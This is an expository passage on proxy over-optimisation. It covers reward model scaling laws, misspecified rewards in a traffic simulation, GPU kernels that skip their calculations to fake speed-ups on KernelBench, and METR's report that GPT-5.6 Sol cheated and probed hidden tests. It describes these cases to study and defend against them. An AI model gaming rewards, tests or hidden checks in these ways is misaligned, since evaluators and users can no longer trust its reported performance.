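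Suppose each pool has 1,000 candidates, and the designer wants 95% confidence that the surrogate badly overrates fewer than 5% of its winners. Testing 59 winners and finding none badly overrated is enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Getting the same guarantee from random designs would take about 60,000 tests, because the designer would have to show that the surrogate badly overrates no more than one design in 20,000. The limit is this strict because, in the worst case, a badly overrated design wins whenever a pool contains one.

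Tests of the first 150 hallucinated proteins, which were in effect selected for their high predicted scores, exposed a fault in AlphaFold2 that its accuracy on natural proteins had not revealed. Ma and Zhao prove that a search that treats a surrogate's predictions as measurements when deciding which design is best is, in some cases, certain to confirm the wrong one. Predictions can safely guide which designs to try next, but the final choice must be based on real evaluations.

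They tested 432 surrogates on tasks such as choosing the architecture of a neural network, where they knew every true score. With enough measurements, the results of testing each surrogate's top-ranked candidates had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with how well the search performed. For R², the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33. They did not test the method on molecules or proteins, where each evaluation takes laboratory work. The designer also has to repeat the test whenever the surrogate is retrained or the search moves to a different kind of candidate.

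## Language models and programs optimised against automatic judges

The surrogates that score molecules and proteins replace laboratory measurements. Developers of language models use similar surrogates to replace human opinion, because training requires judging far more answers than people could read. The judge is usually a second neural network for conversation, while for code it may be a set of tests or a timer.

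### How a reward model scores answers

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a network to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the network predicts that people would choose A 73% of the time.

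Developers can use an automatic judge's scores to pick the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n sampling), or use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to give high-scoring answers more often. Either way, the score is a proxy for what people would think of the answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised harder against a proxy reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

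This experiment shows over-optimisation directly, because on average the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so single questions don't follow the average pattern closely.

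### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. If P₀(y) is the probability that the original gives answer y, and P(y) is the probability after optimisation, then

KL = sum over all y of P(y) · log(P(y) / P₀(y)).

If the original model gives each of two answers half the time and the optimised model always gives the first, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

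With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold score over the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first formula has its peak where the derivative α − 2βd is zero, so d = α/(2β) and the highest gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest score, but it is the distance at which that score occurs.)

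With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The gain would not disappear until about 24 million answers.

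Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold right at the start, where its slope is infinite. Its derivative is α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Under reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the gold score's peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

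More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved them, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reward acted like early stopping, ending the search sooner without improving the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this second result may depend on their training settings.

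They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If the proxy's errors were only normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, as in the earlier example without exploits. But a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Correcting for length alone did not stop the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The same kind of formula fitted its results.

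Developers can also collect new preferences during training and retrain the reward model on them. In the formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d set where the one-round gain peaks, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that each retrained reward model is as good as the first.

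### How much preference data supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with current models and worked out how the effect of data should scale. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified model where gold scores are normally distributed, they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

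where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. Even perfect use of the data can only find the best answer among those it covers.

This limit rises slowly with the amount of data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The limit is also a rough guide to how far to optimise. The allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3.

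In the experiment, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M as M grew from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than log M (99.0%) but well above the square root of M (80.3%) and M itself (57.1%). The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels. They only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written, so the result still needs testing with real reinforcement learning and human preferences.

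### Several judges instead of one

Another common guard is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules from earlier work: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. If three reward models give an answer 2, 2 and −1, the average is 1, the lowest score is −1, and the average minus half the variance is 0.

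All three rules work best when the judges make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the error variance of an average of J judges as

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

where σ² is now the error variance of one judge and ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With ρ = 0.5, five judges have 60% of the error variance of one, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%.

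Searching more answers can cancel this improvement. Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors with light tails, the expected inflation of the best of n answers is at most √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset, where v is the error variance of the combined score. Searching about 2,150 answers with those five judges gives the same bound as searching 100 with one judge.

As with the control models for molecules, comparing the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify such errors from the judges' scores alone. Detecting them requires an outside check, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct. If the check is a single stronger judge, that judge's own errors look like an error shared by all the others.

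*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average reward from four evaluators, one of them the model itself. Training was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the model still learned to exploit the reward, apparently by finding strategies that worked on all four.

### Larger networks and a wrong traffic reward

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the larger language model didn't over-optimise more than the smaller one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases where greater ability made the outcome worse. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for four simulated systems: road traffic, an epidemic, the blood sugar of a diabetic patient and an Atari game. They then trained networks of different sizes on each reward. In some systems they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's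 actions or the quality of its observations.

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. A network controls some of the cars, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, but one proxy replaces journey time with the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down.

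Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to drive. The figures are invented.

| Action of the car on the ramp | Speed on the highway | Average speed of all 20 cars | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Still waiting after ten minutes | 25 m/s | 23.75 m/s | At least 68 s |

The stopped car contributes only one speed of zero out of twenty, and the faster traffic easily outweighs it. But its journey time grows for as long as it waits. The network can exploit this difference even if the traffic simulator has no faults.

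With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of the five, the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. But one of the five results depends on a debatable choice of true reward. Larger networks gave diabetic patients more insulin and reduced their risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the treatment cost more.

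Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would have exposed the traffic problem, where the correlation was negative. In most other cases the correlation was positive, even when the true reward fell.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. The detectors' AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and each detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task.

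The two studies' findings on network size may differ because they compared different networks. Pan and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, and the smallest may have been unable to learn the exploit. Gao and colleagues compared only two language models, both already trained on large amounts of text.

### GPU programs that skipped the work

Programs seem easier to judge than conversation, because a computer can check the output and time the run. KernelBench, a popular test, has 250 problems in which a language model writes kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips (GPUs). For kernels that give the right output, the score is the speed-up over PyTorch, a standard software library.

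In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Meta and Stanford re-examined kernels written by seven recent models and made two corrections. First, they switched on a fast mode for multiplying matrices that PyTorch users can enable with one line of code. KernelBench had left it off, which made PyTorch look slow. Second, they tested each kernel on the original inputs and on three new sets, which had the same values made larger, made smaller or reversed in sign.

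The table gives the average speed-up of kernels by GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models. Below 1, the kernels are slower than PyTorch.

| Problems | Original score | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.85 |
| All, including complete networks | 1.43 | 0.88 |

An apparent gain of 43% became a loss of 12%. One GPT-5.5 kernel had seemed 374 times faster than PyTorch because it skipped the calculation, which happened to give the right answer on the original inputs.

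Most of the correction came from the fairer comparison with PyTorch. For chains of operations, that change alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it further to 0.85. The new inputs mattered more for single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the fairer comparison lowered it to 0.90.

A slow baseline inflates the speed-up of every kernel for a given problem by the same factor, so the fastest kernel still ranks first. But a kernel that skips some of the work can rank above one that does all of it, which leads the designer to choose the wrong program. Zhang and colleagues exclude failed kernels from the average instead of counting them as slow, so the corrected figures cover only the problems that a model solved properly.

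Earlier work found similar exploits. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), excluding the affected tasks lowered that project's overall speed-up from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), reinforcement learning exploited a flaw in the timing to produce an apparent 18-fold speed-up without changing the real speed.

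### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

Exploits can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how reliably it finishes each one.

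In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
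| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 70% if METR counts it as success and 50% if METR leaves those attempts out. The model's time horizon is then below, above or exactly 16 hours, respectively.

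None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. A model that cheats may also be able to solve the task properly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

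### Hidden tests and repeated measurements

Hidden tests caught exploits that KernelBench's own checks had missed, and they are easy to add because they can be run on existing programs. But they cover only the variations that their designers thought of. Zhang and colleagues changed the values of the inputs but not their shapes, since specialising a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it faster. They also published their code, so developers could train models against the same three variations. Drawing new inputs for every test would make it harder to exploit the tests, as it did for Ofria's self-copying programs.

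The tests also have to stay hidden. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes found ways to learn about a task's hidden tests or expected answer. A search that repeatedly receives results from a hidden test can also optimise against it without ever seeing it.

Measuring the result again with a separate instrument protects against a manipulated or misleading timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) combined automatic checks during each run with a language model's review of the code, and rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. That number doesn't include exploits that both checks missed. *CUDA-L1* warns that finding such exploits often takes careful human inspection.

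Telling the model not to cheat is the easiest guard to add and probably the weakest. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents produced apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, and the researchers then added rules against such exploits to every agent's instructions. The paper gives no figures for how well the rules worked. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task forbids, so at least some models break such rules.

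### Physical checks in optical experiments

Hidden tests reject an exploit after the search has found it. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent extra information while it searches. Their agents are language models that run optical experiments, choosing at each step how to change the light, the measurement or the calculation. The three tasks are shaping a laser beam, measuring an object's surface with projected patterns, and reconstructing a light wave's phase from interference fringes.

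After every step, the agent receives a performance score. With OPERA's feedback, it also receives residuals, separate numbers that measure how far the experiment departs from particular physical conditions. In beam shaping, for example, the score could rise while light moved outside the intended area, and one residual measures that stray light. This resembles using the law 1 + R = T to find a surrogate's errors, except that here the agent receives the violations as feedback and can correct them.

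The researchers also calculated the true physical performance from information they withheld from the agent. They counted how often a decision raised the score without improving that performance.

| Feedback to the agent | Ordinary instruction | Instruction to raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 23.6% | 39.0% |
| Score and residuals | 0.9% | 1.9% |

An agent could also lower this percentage without making progress, since decisions that leave the score unchanged don't count. But the agents with residuals reached the physical target and stayed there more often, in 75.8% of 270 problems, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four simpler strategies. In one of those strategies, the agent received meaningless numbers in the same format, so extra numbers alone don't explain the improvement.

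In another comparison, Xu and colleagues found that keeping the residuals separate reduced false improvements. The rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% with all the violations added into one number, and 2.3% with the full list. A single total can show that something is wrong without showing which condition to correct.

The language model contributed less than the residuals. A fixed rule using the same residuals needed slightly less of the experimental budget than the language model under familiar conditions, and slightly more under changed ones. Constrained Bayesian optimisation (a standard search method) and methods designed for each task ended with slightly better physical performance than the agents.

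All these rates come from simulators, where Xu and colleagues knew the true state of each experiment. They then ran selected procedures on three real instruments without further adjustment. In the main surface-measurement set-up, the procedure used 60.0% of the allowed projections on average, compared with 95.8% for a standard sequence. This shows that the procedures can work on real equipment, but the researchers did not measure how often the score rose without physical improvement on the real instruments.

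The residuals cover only conditions that someone has thought to check and can calculate from the observations. An agent could still exploit a condition missing from both the score and the residuals. Adapting OPERA to a new instrument also means working out a new list of conditions.
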